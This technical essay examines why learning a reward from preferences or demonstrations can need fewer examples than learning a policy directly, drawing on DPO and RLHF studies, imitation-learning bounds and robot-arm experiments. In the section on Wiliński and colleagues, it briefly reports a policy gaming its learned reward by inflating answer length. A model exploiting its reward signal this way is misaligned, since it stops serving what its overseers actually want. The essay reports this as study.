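A maze illustrates why a reward can take fewer examples to learn than a policy. To learn the reward, a learner needs to see some routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, and that people prefer these to anything else. To learn the policy directly from preferences, it needs enough examples to rank the possible directions of movement from every cell.

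This doesn't yet explain the result, because two networks of the same size can represent equally many functions. Swamy and colleagues also assume that large neural networks, trained in the usual way, learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. They list several proposed reasons without committing to any. If people's preferences follow a simple reward, training will tend to find it among the simple rewards, which are a small part of what the network can represent. Reinforcement learning then returns a policy from the induced policy class of those simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies.

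They support this with a second theorem. Suppose that, for every simple reward, the policy class contains the policy that maximizes that reward plus an entropy bonus. Then learning the best simple reward and optimizing it gives the same policy as maximum likelihood restricted to the policies that simple rewards induce. Reinforcement learning is then a practical way to impose that restriction, as the planner was on Abbeel and Ng's grid.

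A policy network has the same bias toward simple functions, but it has a harder function to learn. For the best policy, the score of token a after text s is, up to a constant that depends only on s,

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(y))

where the sum runs over every complete answer y that begins with s followed by a. Each next-token probability therefore has to reflect the value of all possible continuations. Converting between the policy and Q takes only a logarithm or an exponential, but getting from r to either of them means solving a planning problem. The rewards and their best policies match one to one, and yet r can be simple while Q is complicated.

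Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model to test whether summaries are easier to judge than to write. When they used it to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of equal size. A much larger reward model brought no clear improvement, but a larger policy did help. Network size is only a rough measure of how complicated a function is, but these results match what their explanation predicts.

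### Tasks where the advantage disappeared

If the explanation is right, learning a reward first should lose its advantage when producing a good answer is no harder than checking one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways on the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The researchers first simplified the policy by asking for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. The model trained with DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of training with a reward model raised this to 23.2%. The gain was 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 on full summaries. The source of the labels is unlikely to explain the smaller gain, because GPT-4o also labeled the pairs in the test with narrower data, where the gain was 8.4 points.

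They then made the reward more complex by ranking full-length summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference summary in the same order. An exact checker would need a table of all the reference summaries, and anyone with that table could copy out the right one. DPO scored 0.354, and the extra round with a reward model scored 0.352. A second pass of DPO scored 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

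The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence about the gap. The reward model was not given the reference summaries for new posts, so it could not have learned to predict this score well. A poor reward model helps little, regardless of how hard the answers are to produce.

### Checking without being able to produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They study the score that DPO derives from a policy π, β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the starting model and β is a fixed positive number. This score often predicts preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model does. A natural explanation is that the policy must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them.

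Razin and colleagues prove that a language model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them reliably. The derived score can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if training multiplies the total probability of correct answers by at most exp(δ/β). When δ = β, that limit is about 2.7, so a model that starts out producing a correct answer once in a billion tries could become a perfect checker and still produce one fewer than three times in a billion.

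An experiment with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model confirmed this on another hard search problem, in which the model must find a tour of a map that visits every town once and returns to the start. The policy-derived score separated valid tours from invalid ones on unseen maps with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the same policy failed to produce a single valid tour.

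This weakens one of Swamy and colleagues' arguments. They took the reward model's better predictions on held-out preferences as a sign that a policy must learn something as complicated as producing answers. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of producing answers may still explain why policies trained with RLHF outperform those trained with DPO.

The researchers attribute the difference in predictions to the policy's dependence on particular tokens. A reward model scores an internal representation of the whole answer, so training on one answer also shifts the scores of others with a similar meaning. A policy-derived score depends on the exact words, and raising it for one answer can lower it for a paraphrase. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to score agreeing replies above disagreeing ones, then reworded the replies. The reward models still ranked every pair correctly,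 while the policy-derived scores ranked about 2% of pairs correctly.

The difference was smaller on realistic data, and in one case it reversed. These are average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general chat preferences:

| Test pairs | Reward model | Policy-derived score |
|---|---|---|
| New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
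| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

With two-word summaries, the advantage of learning a reward first nearly disappeared. Dependence on tokens doesn't readily explain this. Razin and colleagues' proof that policy-derived scores fail on unseen words concerns one-token answers, so the problem need not fade as answers get shorter. Swamy and colleagues' account fits the result better.

### A provable saving with equal numbers of parameters

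In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) construct a task in which the reward learner needs fewer preferences even though both models have the same number of parameters. Each answer has two tokens. The part of the reward that depends on the first token uses d features, of which only k matter. Given n preference pairs, a reward learner that looks for a reward with few nonzero weights can reach an error of order k log d / n. A policy fitted by DPO has an error of order d/n, and no other fitting method does better for large n.

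The policy does not get this benefit because its probability for the first token must also account for the value of the second token that follows, which generally makes all d weights nonzero. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k ln d is about 69, so the reward learner needs roughly one-fourteenth as many pairs for the same error, ignoring constants. If the whole answer is a single choice, the reward and the policy have the same weights, so the reward learner no longer needs fewer pairs, which is consistent with the two-word test.

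Achieving the factor of 14 requires a search over sparse rewards, which may be too slow to run. A practical method has a guaranteed error of order √(k log d / n), which improves on d/n only while the error is above about 0.07 in this example. Reward learning also requires knowing in advance that few features matter.

Shi and colleagues ran a small experiment with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about the safety and quality of answers. Over three seeds, the reward model outperformed the score derived from the policy when data were scarce. In other experiments, RLHF did better than DPO when they restricted the policy and worse when they restricted the reward model. The advantage of learning a reward therefore depends on which function the network can represent well.

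### Inferring a reward from demonstrated answers

Several methods apply IRL to language models using only demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) review the field in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, a maximum-likelihood method, and all such methods can fail when several answers are equally good. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) describes a method that learns a reward and a policy together, and reports that this method is more efficient than supervised fine-tuning.

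Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) compare the two approaches directly in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, which were complete answers to prompts, with separate versions for adults and children. The learner was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The reward was computed from eight features of an answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, together with their squares and products. It had 44 weights and a constant for each audience. The reward class was therefore far smaller than the policy class, unlike in Swamy and colleagues' experiments.

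The method trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrated answers from the policy's own, using these features. The reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the classifier gives to its being a demonstration. Reinforcement learning raises this reward, and the method keeps refitting the classifier as the policy changes. A separate language model judged the results against the original model's answers:

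| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| IRL | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then IRL | 65.5% | 85.8% |

With 500 demonstrations, IRL scored 6.7 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on average, though the 95% intervals overlap slightly. IRL did much better for adults (68.2% against 46.9%) but worse for children (60.8% against 68.6%). With 4,000 demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning overtook IRL, and using both did best.

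Which method does better at 4,000 depends on the features. When Wiliński and colleagues left out length as a feature, IRL alone rose from 72.1% to 84.6%, above supervised fine-tuning. When they stopped refitting the classifier, the policy that started from supervised fine-tuning learned to earn reward by writing longer answers. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate was 58.1% instead of 85.8%.

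Some of IRL's advantage comes from outside the demonstrations. A 27-billion-parameter language model supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which supervised fine-tuning did not use. Maximizing the plain average of these scores, without learning a reward from demonstrations, gave 72.4%, about the same as IRL's 72.1%. The learned weights mattered more after supervised fine-tuning, where maximizing the plain average gave only 73.8%.

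Wiliński and colleagues also tried two other settings with 4,000 demonstrations each. On a different set of prompts, with answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2, IRL alone won 71.7% of comparisons and supervised fine-tuning won 56.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, neither method alone did much better than the original model (51.7% and 50.1%), but IRL after supervised fine-tuning reached 61.8%. The intervals in all these comparisons account for the limited number of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

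## What the learner needs besides demonstrations

The argument's third premise is that the learner can plan and has a correct model of the dynamics, meaning how its actions change its situation. For a language model the dynamics are already known, because each chosen token is added to the text. A robot has to learn what its actions do, and until it has, it can't use a learned reward to decide how to act. A learner that needs fewer demonstrations therefore needs more interaction with the environment, simulation or computation.

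A learner that can try out its own behavior, or predict it with a model, can also detect when it drifts from the demonstrated states and learn to return. This advantage doesn't depend on a compact reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) lists the two advantages separately: a small reward class narrows the policies the learner considers, and practice in the environment protects it from compounding errors. Many experiments give the IRL method both advantages and the cloner neither, so better results from IRL don't show which advantage mattered.

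### How small errors build up

Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A cloner breaks this assumption as soon as it acts, because its actions determine which states it meets next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors compound as a result, and gave a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

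In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use a short calculation to explain why a cloner's loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts H steps and each step is worth one point. The cloner makes an error with probability ε at each step and earns nothing after its first error.

1. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹.

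2. An error at step t costs the H − t + 1 points that remain.

3. Adding up all the steps gives an expected loss of Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᴴ⁻¹, which is at most εH² and never more than H.

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the numbers are as follows:

| Steps in the task | Points lost if the first error is fatal | Points lost if each error costs one point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
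| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by about 89 when the learner cannot recover, and by 10 when it can.

The calculation converts an error rate into a loss, but it doesn't show how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach that error rate. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a learner that errs at rate ε loses on the order of εH². Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a cloner given one trajectory of that task performs perfectly, because it makes no errors.

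They therefore counted demonstrations directly, for a learner that stores a separate action for every state at every step and doesn't know the dynamics. After N trajectories from a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance of being in a state that no trajectory covers is of order |S|/N at each step, where |S| is the number of states. Substituting this for ε gives a loss of order |S|H²/N. Cloning achieves this rate, and no method does better in the worst case. With 100 states, 100 steps and a permitted loss of one point, cloning needs about a million trajectories, ignoring constant factors.

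### Long tasks that are no harder to copy

The square disappears if the learner uses the same small policy class for the whole task. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, its policy is one of |Π| candidates, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with all m recorded trajectories.

1. Consider a candidate that departs from the demonstrator somewhere along the way in more than a fraction p of trajectories. It agrees with all m recordings with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which is less than e⁻ᵖᵐ.

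2. The chance that any such candidate survives is at most |Π|e⁻ᵖᵐ. Setting this equal to δ gives p = ln(|Π|/δ)/m.

3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy therefore follows the demonstrator from start to finish in all but a fraction p of new trajectories. In those it can lose at most R, the highest total score available, so its expected loss is at most R ln(|Π|/δ)/m.

The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound. The maximum-likelihood bound that Joshi and colleagues built on work by Foster and colleagues has the same form if we treat a whole trajectory as one answer. For 1,024 policies and 95% confidence, about 200 trajectories reduce the risk of ever departing from the demonstrator to 5%. If the task gives one point for success at the end, the loss is at most 5% whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

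This is consistent with the table above. A trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 labeled states, so the error rate per step falls as tasks get longer, which cancels one of the two factors of H. The other factor comes from the total score, so it remains if every step earns a point and disappears if the total is fixed.

The quadratic dependence on the number of steps returns when each step needs its own rule. With 1,024 candidate rules for each of 100 steps, the class contains 1,024¹⁰⁰ policies, and the number of trajectories rises from 200 to about 13,900. The learner that Rajaraman and colleagues studied is an extreme case because it fills in a separate table for every step.

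With 25 demonstrations, simple cloning matches the demonstrator on some standard simulated walking and running tasks, even though they can last 1,000 steps. Swamy and colleagues gave each learner that many demonstrations, so they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. The demonstrations contained no such disturbances, so the cloner had no recoveries to copy, while the IRL methods could practice them.

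### What knowing the dynamics adds

Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) also studied a learner that knows the dynamics exactly, while allowing any reward between 0 and 1 for each state, action and step. Allowing all these rewards rules out no policies, so any gain must come from knowing the dynamics. Their method copies the demonstrator in states the recordings cover. In other states, it chooses actions so that it visits each state about as often as the demonstrator does. This reduces the loss to order |S|H³ᐟ²/N, so the earlier example needs about 100,000 trajectories instead of a million.

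Rajaraman, Han and colleagues proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) that the power of 3/2 is the best possible once a task has at least three states. They then added the assumption behind IRL, that the demonstrator is optimal for the true reward. Under this assumption, the loss for tasks with three states and a reward only at the end drops to order 1/N (apart from logarithms), however long the task is. Without it, no method can guarantee even √H/N. When the dynamics are unknown, however, assuming an optimal demonstrator doesn't improve the worst case. An optimal action shows that the alternatives were no better, but a learner can use this only if it knows where the alternatives lead.

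A small example from Swamy and colleagues shows what a learner can gain from predicting its own later mistakes. A track has three rows, and every step that ends in the top two rows earns a point. The demonstrator always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's later steps are already fixed, and at the second step it slips down a row 10% of the time and never comes back up. A cloner copies the demonstrator and goes straight ahead at the first step, so over 100 steps it loses 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 points on average. A learner that tries out its first move together with the later steps finds that moving up is better, because a slip then only takes it back to the middle row and it loses no points. To find this out, it needs a reward that is equal for the top and middle rows, and it needs to see where its own later steps lead.

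The demonstrator can also help a learner that has drifted from the demonstrations by showing it what to do in the states it reaches. Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that do this, in which control passes gradually from the demonstrator's policy to the learned one over several rounds. Both did well on a racing game and on Mario Bros. These methods need no reward or planner, but they take more of the demonstrator's time. They also don't improve the worst case for tabular problems, where Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the loss stays at order |S|H²/N even if the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do in every state it visits.

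### Adversarial imitation

The best-known experiment in favor of IRL with neural networks mainly shows the benefit of practice. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the design that Wiliński and colleagues later used for language models. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's, and its output provides the reward. Ho and Ermon's classifier classified single state-action pairs.

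Ho and Ermon tested the adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks. They varied the number of demonstrated trajectories and kept each one to about 50 state-action pairs. On most tasks, the method reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance with every data set. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every data set, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60%. With enough data, cloning performed satisfactorily on four other walking and running tasks. On Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial method. The smallest Reacher set that Ho and Ermon discuss has four trajectories, or about 200 pairs.

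A compact reward cannot easily explain these results. The classifier could represent almost any function of state and action, and its network had the same two layers of 100 units as the policy network. Ho and Ermon also tested two methods with small reward classes, one using the linear rewards of Abbeel and Ng and the other those of Syed and Schapire. These linear methods came close to the demonstrator on the simple classic tasks, with fewer demonstrations than cloning needed. On a four-legged walker, they did worse than choosing actions at random. If a small reward class explained the advantage, the linear methods should have done best. But all three methods got the same amount of practice in the environment, and the one with the largest reward class did best on nearly every task.

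The size of the reward class still matters. Ho and Ermon proved that with no restriction on the reward, IRL followed by reinforcement learning reproduces exactly how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action. With a finite set of recordings, the learner would then try to avoid every state missing from the recordings. The learner therefore needs something that makes it treat similar states alike, and in their experiments the classifier network did this.

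The method used few demonstrations, but it took a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as training the original demonstrator by reinforcement learning on the true reward.

### Robot arms and the number of demonstrations

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, compared learning methods on 12 simulated tasks for a robot arm with two cameras, such as opening a door or putting groceries in the right bins. The cloner was a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements. Their own method, SAILOR, starts from the same cloned policy and adds three things:

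1. A world model, which is a network that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. It learns from the demonstrations and from the robot's own attempts.

2. A reward model, which learns to score the demonstrator's states above the robot's own.

3. A planner. At each step the cloned policy proposes the next eight movements. The planner tries 256 small corrections to them inside the world model, keeps the best and repeats this six times. The robot makes one movement and then plans again.

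Each task had three data sets, ranging from 1, 3 and 5 demonstrations for the door to 50, 75 and 100 for the hardest tasks. SAILOR succeeded more often than the cloner on every task with every data set, and the gap was particularly large with few demonstrations. On three tasks, Jain and colleagues then gave the cloner up to 200 demonstrations, which they describe as about five to ten times as many. The cloner's success rate leveled off after about 100 and stayed below SAILOR's.

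Learning a reward saves many demonstrations but requires a lot of practice. The last column below gives the smallest possible number of attempts, which is the practice budget divided by the longest permitted attempt.

| Task | Demonstrations | Steps of practice | Attempts, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 1 to 5 | 100,000 | 500 |
| Pull a cube to a marked area | 10 to 20 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
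| Put cereal in the correct bin | 20 to 30 | 500,000 | 3,333 |
| Put bread and a can in their bins | 50 to 100 | 500,000 | 1,250 |

For the cereal task, the choice is between about 170 more demonstrations, with which the cloner still performs worse, and more than 3,000 attempts by the robot. The attempts are easy to run in a simulator, where training with 500,000 steps took 36 hours on one graphics processor. With a physical arm, someone would have to put the cereal back after each attempt.

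Jain and colleagues suggest that SAILOR does so well with few demonstrations because it learns to judge outcomes instead of learning only to produce actions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gave the same explanation for language models. The comparison with the cloner cannot confirm it, because SAILOR also practiced and the cloner did not. Another test compared SAILOR with a method that also had a learned reward and practice, but used the reward to adjust the diffusion policy directly, without a world model. That method did worse than SAILOR even with five times as much interaction. A reward and access to the environment were therefore not enough to match SAILOR, and much of the result depended on how well the learner could plan.

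### The price of practice

Suppose a learner knows the true reward but not the dynamics. Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) compare the worst-case rates for reinforcement learning and for imitation. After N episodes, a reinforcement learner's loss is of order √(H³|S||A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions, while a cloner's loss after N demonstrations is of order |S|H²/N. With 100 states, 100 steps, four actions and a permitted loss of five points out of 100, the cloner needs about 200,000 demonstrations, and the learner that knows the reward needs about 16 million episodes of trial and error. That is about 80 episodes for each demonstration, so a learner that has to discover the dynamics can need far more data than a cloner, even if it knows the reward perfectly.

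IRL may have to repeat this process many times, because the usual methods solve a new reinforcement learning problem each time they revise the reward. The number of interactions can also be far higher when there are too many states to list. Swamy and colleagues prove that the usual methods may need on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions to get within half the best possible value, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. Abbeel and Ng's highway has five actions, so two seconds of driving at ten decisions a second could take on the order of 5²⁰ interactions, or about 95 trillion.

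*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a branching tree in which the demonstrator always goes left. A candidate reward may give one point at the end of the demonstrator's path and another at the end of an arbitrary path. To find the best policy for that reward, the learner may have to search the whole tree. This search is unnecessary because the learner only has to do as well as the demonstrator, and the recordings already show the demonstrator's path.

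Swamy and colleagues use this by starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations. The learner first works out what to do near the end of the task, then a little earlier, and so on back to the start. The number of interactions in each round grows only as T³|A|². Doubling the task's length, T, multiplies that number by eight, whereas it squares |A|ᵀ.

However, compounding error then returns, because a learner that practices only from the demonstrator's states gets no practice in the states its own mistakes lead to. In the worst case, its loss again grows with T². Swamy and colleagues therefore mix the two kinds of practice, for example by starting half the runs from demonstrated states and half from the normal start. The mixture found good policies significantly faster than ordinary IRL on four of five simulated tasks. In the mazes, starting every run from a demonstrated state worked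 best, probably because finding the way is the hard part there. These methods require placing the learner in any chosen state, which is possible in most simulators but usually not in the physical world.

A less demanding method is to mix the demonstrations into the stored experience the reinforcement learner trains on. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this significantly sped up learning on four simulated movement tasks, though the learner still needed about 0.7 to 1.5 million steps to reach 90% of the demonstrator's performance. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) proposes adding other recorded data when expert demonstrations are scarce, so that the learner needs less practice.

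### When the model of the dynamics is wrong

Piot and colleagues changed the dynamics after the learner had inferred a reward, but they gave the planner the exact new dynamics. A mistaken model of the dynamics is a different problem because it can also distort the reward the learner infers.

Suppose the learner at the hundred forks believes that every detour takes five steps more than it really does. The traveler takes the detour at fork 30 and the mud at fork 31, so the learner concludes that the mud penalty m is between 35 and 36, when it is actually 30.5. If the learner plans with the same mistaken model, the two errors cancel, and it chooses correctly at all 100 forks. If someone then corrects the model without having the learner infer the reward again, the learner does worse, because it wrongly takes the detour at forks 31 to 35.

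Errors that vary from place to place don't cancel so neatly. If the learner's only error is thinking that the detour at fork 30 takes 35 steps, the two demonstrations imply that m is at least 35 and at most 31, so no reward fits both, even though the traveler made no mistake.

The learner may also misjudge what the demonstrator can do. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) uses a task with five states. From state 1, action a leads to state 2 and action b to state 3. From state 2, action a leads to state 4 and action b to state 5. States 3, 4 and 5 are final and give 1, 0 and 2 points per step, respectively, forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, going from state 1 to state 5 is worth 16.2 points and going to state 3 is worth 9, so action a is the best choice in state 1.

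Now suppose that, for the demonstrator, action a works only 5% of the time in state 1 and otherwise has no effect. Trying for state 5 is then worth about 5.6 points, so the demonstrator chooses state 3. A learner that assumes action a always works will infer that the reward in state 3 is at least 90% of the reward in state 5, when it is really half. Repeated demonstrations of the same choice will reinforce this mistake.

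Lopes and Melo consider a teacher whose learners differ in what their actions do. They prove that if the same reward makes different policies optimal for two learners, no single set of demonstrations can teach it to both. In a simulated lesson in brushing teeth, one learner could not hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. Showing both learners the demonstrations designed for one of them lost 4% or 50% of the value on average, depending on which learner they were designed for. Teaching both correctly took 0.8 demonstrated pairs per state, compared with 0.4 or 0.5 for one learner's set alone.

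They also bound the difference in a policy's performance under two sets of dynamics. It is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the difference between the two tables of transition probabilities, times the average overall size of the two value functions. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 99, so a difference of 0.01 between the tables allows a performance gap almost as large as the values themselves. In a long task, a small error in the dynamics can therefore make a policy perform much worse.

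Practice lets a learner correct its world model where the model needs to be accurate, which for SAILOR is only near the states that the demonstrator and the robot visit. On the cereal task, training the model on data from both improved the final success rate. Performance also did not fall when Jain and colleagues raised the number of candidate corrections from 256 to 2,048, although considering more candidates with a faulty model or reward could have led the robot to choose worse actions.

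### Does the learner already need the teacher's policy?

Lopes and Melo raise a more basic objection to the small demonstration counts in earlier work on teaching. The usual inequality that a demonstration puts on the reward weights compares two sets of feature totals, and both depend on what the teacher would do afterward. To use it, the learner must know the teacher's policy or be able to sample from it. Lopes and Melo say this is often unrealistic, and a learner that already had the whole policy would not need any demonstrations.

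How much this changes the number of demonstrations needed depends on the task and on what counts as one demonstration. It makes no difference at the forks, where two demonstrations are still enough. The two branches rejoin, so whatever the traveler does later adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

The five-state task can be altered so that the number of demonstrations needed does change. Let state 3 give no reward, state 5 a reward of x and state 4 a reward of −x, where x is positive but the learner doesn't know its sign. The teacher demonstrates action a in state 1, which leads to state 2. A learner that knows the teacher would go on to state 5 can infer that x is not negative. This also tells it what to do in state 2, so one demonstration is enough. A learner that doesn't know the teacher's next move learns nothing about the sign of x, because going to state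 2 makes sense either way. If x were negative, state 4 would give the positive reward. This learner needs a second demonstration, in state 2.

A single trajectory from state 1 would have shown both moves. In tasks without chance, whole trajectories remove the difficulty altogether, provided the learner can plan:

1. The recording shows every feature that the teacher ran up after the demonstrated action, so the learner can score that branch under any candidate weights.

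2. For the branch not taken, the learner plans the best continuation under the same weights. This scores at least as much as whatever the teacher would have done there.

3. If the demonstrated branch is at least as good as the best continuation, it is also at least as good as the teacher's. Every reward that passes this test therefore satisfies the usual inequality too.

Such a learner rules out at least as many rewards as one that knows the teacher's policy, so it needs no more trajectories than that learner does. But it needs more computation, since it has to plan for each candidate reward. When chance affects the outcome, a trajectory shows only one of the possible continuations, so the learner may need more trajectories.

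Brown and Niekum's results suggest that the objection matters little on their grids, even for single pairs. Their teaching program knew the demonstrator's policy, but the learner received only the chosen pairs and still made very few mistakes.

Lopes and Melo instead solve for the value of each state directly, which avoids the need for the teacher's policy. If the teacher takes action a in state s, the expected value of the next state must be higher under a than under any other action, by at least a small margin. Besides the demonstrations, these constraints require only the dynamics. The learner picks the values with the highest total that satisfy the constraints, then derives a reward from them.

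However, this gives the learner one unknown number for every state, with no features to connect them. In the original five-state task, a demonstration in state 2 shows that state 5 is better than state 4 but doesn't settle the choice in state 1. The teacher therefore has to demonstrate the action in both states where the choice matters, just as when teaching a table of actions. On random problems with 5 to 20 states, a set of demonstrations for Lopes and Melo's learner contained 0.83 pairs per state on average. Brown and Niekum's used 17 pairs for 81 cells, or 0.21 per cell. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but Brown and Niekum's learner was given the information that eight weights determined the reward of every cell, while Lopes and Melo's was not.

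A learner that knows neither the dynamics nor the expert's policy needs even more help. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most IRL methods assume known dynamics, and that some also assume a known policy. It studies a learner that has to find out both by exploring the environment and asking the expert what to do. In its opening example, the learner starts in the middle of several paths and cannot learn what any of them is like from the expert's recommendations alone. It has to walk down them, and it can choose its route to narrow down the possible rewards as quickly as possible.

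## When several rewards fit the same demonstrations

The argument's fourth premise is that all rewards consistent with the demonstrations lead to equally good behavior. At the hundred forks, two demonstrations narrowed the mud penalty m to between 30 and 31, and the exact value made no difference to a traveler on foot. Whether the ambiguity is harmless depends on how the remaining rewards differ and where the learner will use them.

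### How two rewards can differ

Two rewards may differ only in scale. Multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies every policy's total by that number, so the best policy stays the best under any dynamics. But scale matters if someone later combines the learned reward with another score, such as a new penalty for using fuel.

Rewards that fit the same demonstrations may also differ by a constant. If the task never ends, adding c to every step adds the same c/(1 − γ) to every policy's total, so the best policy doesn't change. If the task can end, a policy that finishes sooner collects c fewer times, so the best policy can change. On the six-state grid from Brown and Niekum, suppose a white cell scores −1 and the grey cell −3, so the best policy heads for the goal. Adding 2 to both gives 1 and −1, and the best policy is now to stay among the white cells forever. In a task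 that never ends, a reward that is the same everywhere fits any demonstration.

A third difference is potential-based shaping, which moves reward from one step to another. It uses a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. When the discounted shaping terms are summed over a whole trajectory, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions don't affect the starting state s₀, so shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

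A shaped reward can still lead to the wrong action when the dynamics change. Suppose a visitor can turn left to a café or right to a park, after which the task ends. Being in the café is worth 10 points and γ is 0.9, so turning left is worth 9. Shaping with Φ(café) = 10, and zero elsewhere, removes the 10 points from the café and gives 9 points for arriving there. A learner whose rewards depend only on the current state and action would attach those 9 points to turning left. If the café and the park then swap places, its planner still turns left, reaches the park and earns nothing under the true reward.

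Finally, two rewards may really value different things, as when one puts the mud penalty at 35 and another at 45.

| Difference between the rewards | Same best policy where the demonstrator acted? | Same best policy under new dynamics? |
|---|---|---|
| A positive factor | Yes | Yes |
| A constant added to every step | Yes, if the task never ends | Yes, if the task never ends |
| Shaping, in a reward that depends on the next state | Yes | Yes, if γ stays the same |
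| Shaping, in a reward that depends only on state and action | Yes | Not always |
| What the rewards value | Only if no choice there depends on it | Not always |

### Zero loss in the same environment

Brown and Niekum state a proposition that supports the premise. If the teacher's whole policy is optimal under a set of weights, and the resulting reward is not the same in every state, then a learner that plans with that reward loses nothing under the true reward. Their teaching program relies on this when it stops without identifying the true weights.

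The proposition needs a condition about ties, because the inequalities guarantee that no policy beats the teacher's but allow others to equal it. On the six-state grid, the conditions are w₀ ≤ 0 for white cells and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ for the grey one. The weights w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1 satisfy both, and the reward is not constant. With these weights, white cells carry no penalty, so walking into the outer wall forever scores zero, the same as the teacher's route to the goal, and a planner could return either policy. If the true weights are −1 and −3, the teacher's route from the top right corner loses about 4.1 points, while staying in the corner loses 10.

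The other edge of the region, where w₁ = 2.539w₀, is less dangerous. There, the shortcut through the grey cell ties with the long way around, and taking it loses 4.51 points instead of 4.10.

The learner therefore has to break ties as the teacher would. Brown and Niekum assume that a teacher chooses evenly among optimal actions. A learner that used this assumption would reject w₀ = 0, which the inequalities alone allow, because a teacher with those weights would sometimes have walked into the wall. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that, even with ties, the consistent rewards are exactly those with the same optimal actions as the teacher's reward in every state, provided the teacher takes each optimal action some of the time and the learner knows the teacher's policy in every state.

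A learner that draws weights at random from the region will almost never land exactly on an edge, but one that prefers rewards with few nonzero weights would choose w₀ = 0, which is on an edge. Weights near an edge can also cause problems. With w₀ = −0.001 and w₁ = −1, the teacher's policy is the only optimal one, but it beats staying in the corner by just 0.006 points, so a planner with an error of 0.01 might not find it.

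### A gap between the forks

Suppose the traveler lives where there are no forks numbered 31 to 49. A teacher shows the detour at fork 30 and the mud at fork 50, so m lies between 30 and 50. Every value in between gives the right action at all 81 forks there. The two demonstrations therefore teach the task completely, even though m could still be 31 or 49.

Now the learner moves to a place with all 100 forks. The same two demonstrations leave 19 of them undecided. If the learner assumes that m is 40, it wrongly takes the detour at forks 31 to 39 and is indifferent at fork 40. The traveler, whose m is 30.5, would cross the mud at all ten of these forks.

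A teacher can fix this with one more demonstration, at fork 31. A learner that picks its own questions needs up to five, because the switch from detour to mud could come after any of 20 forks. A learner that gets random demonstrations needs 100 more on average before it sees fork 31. Repeating the original demonstrations would never help.

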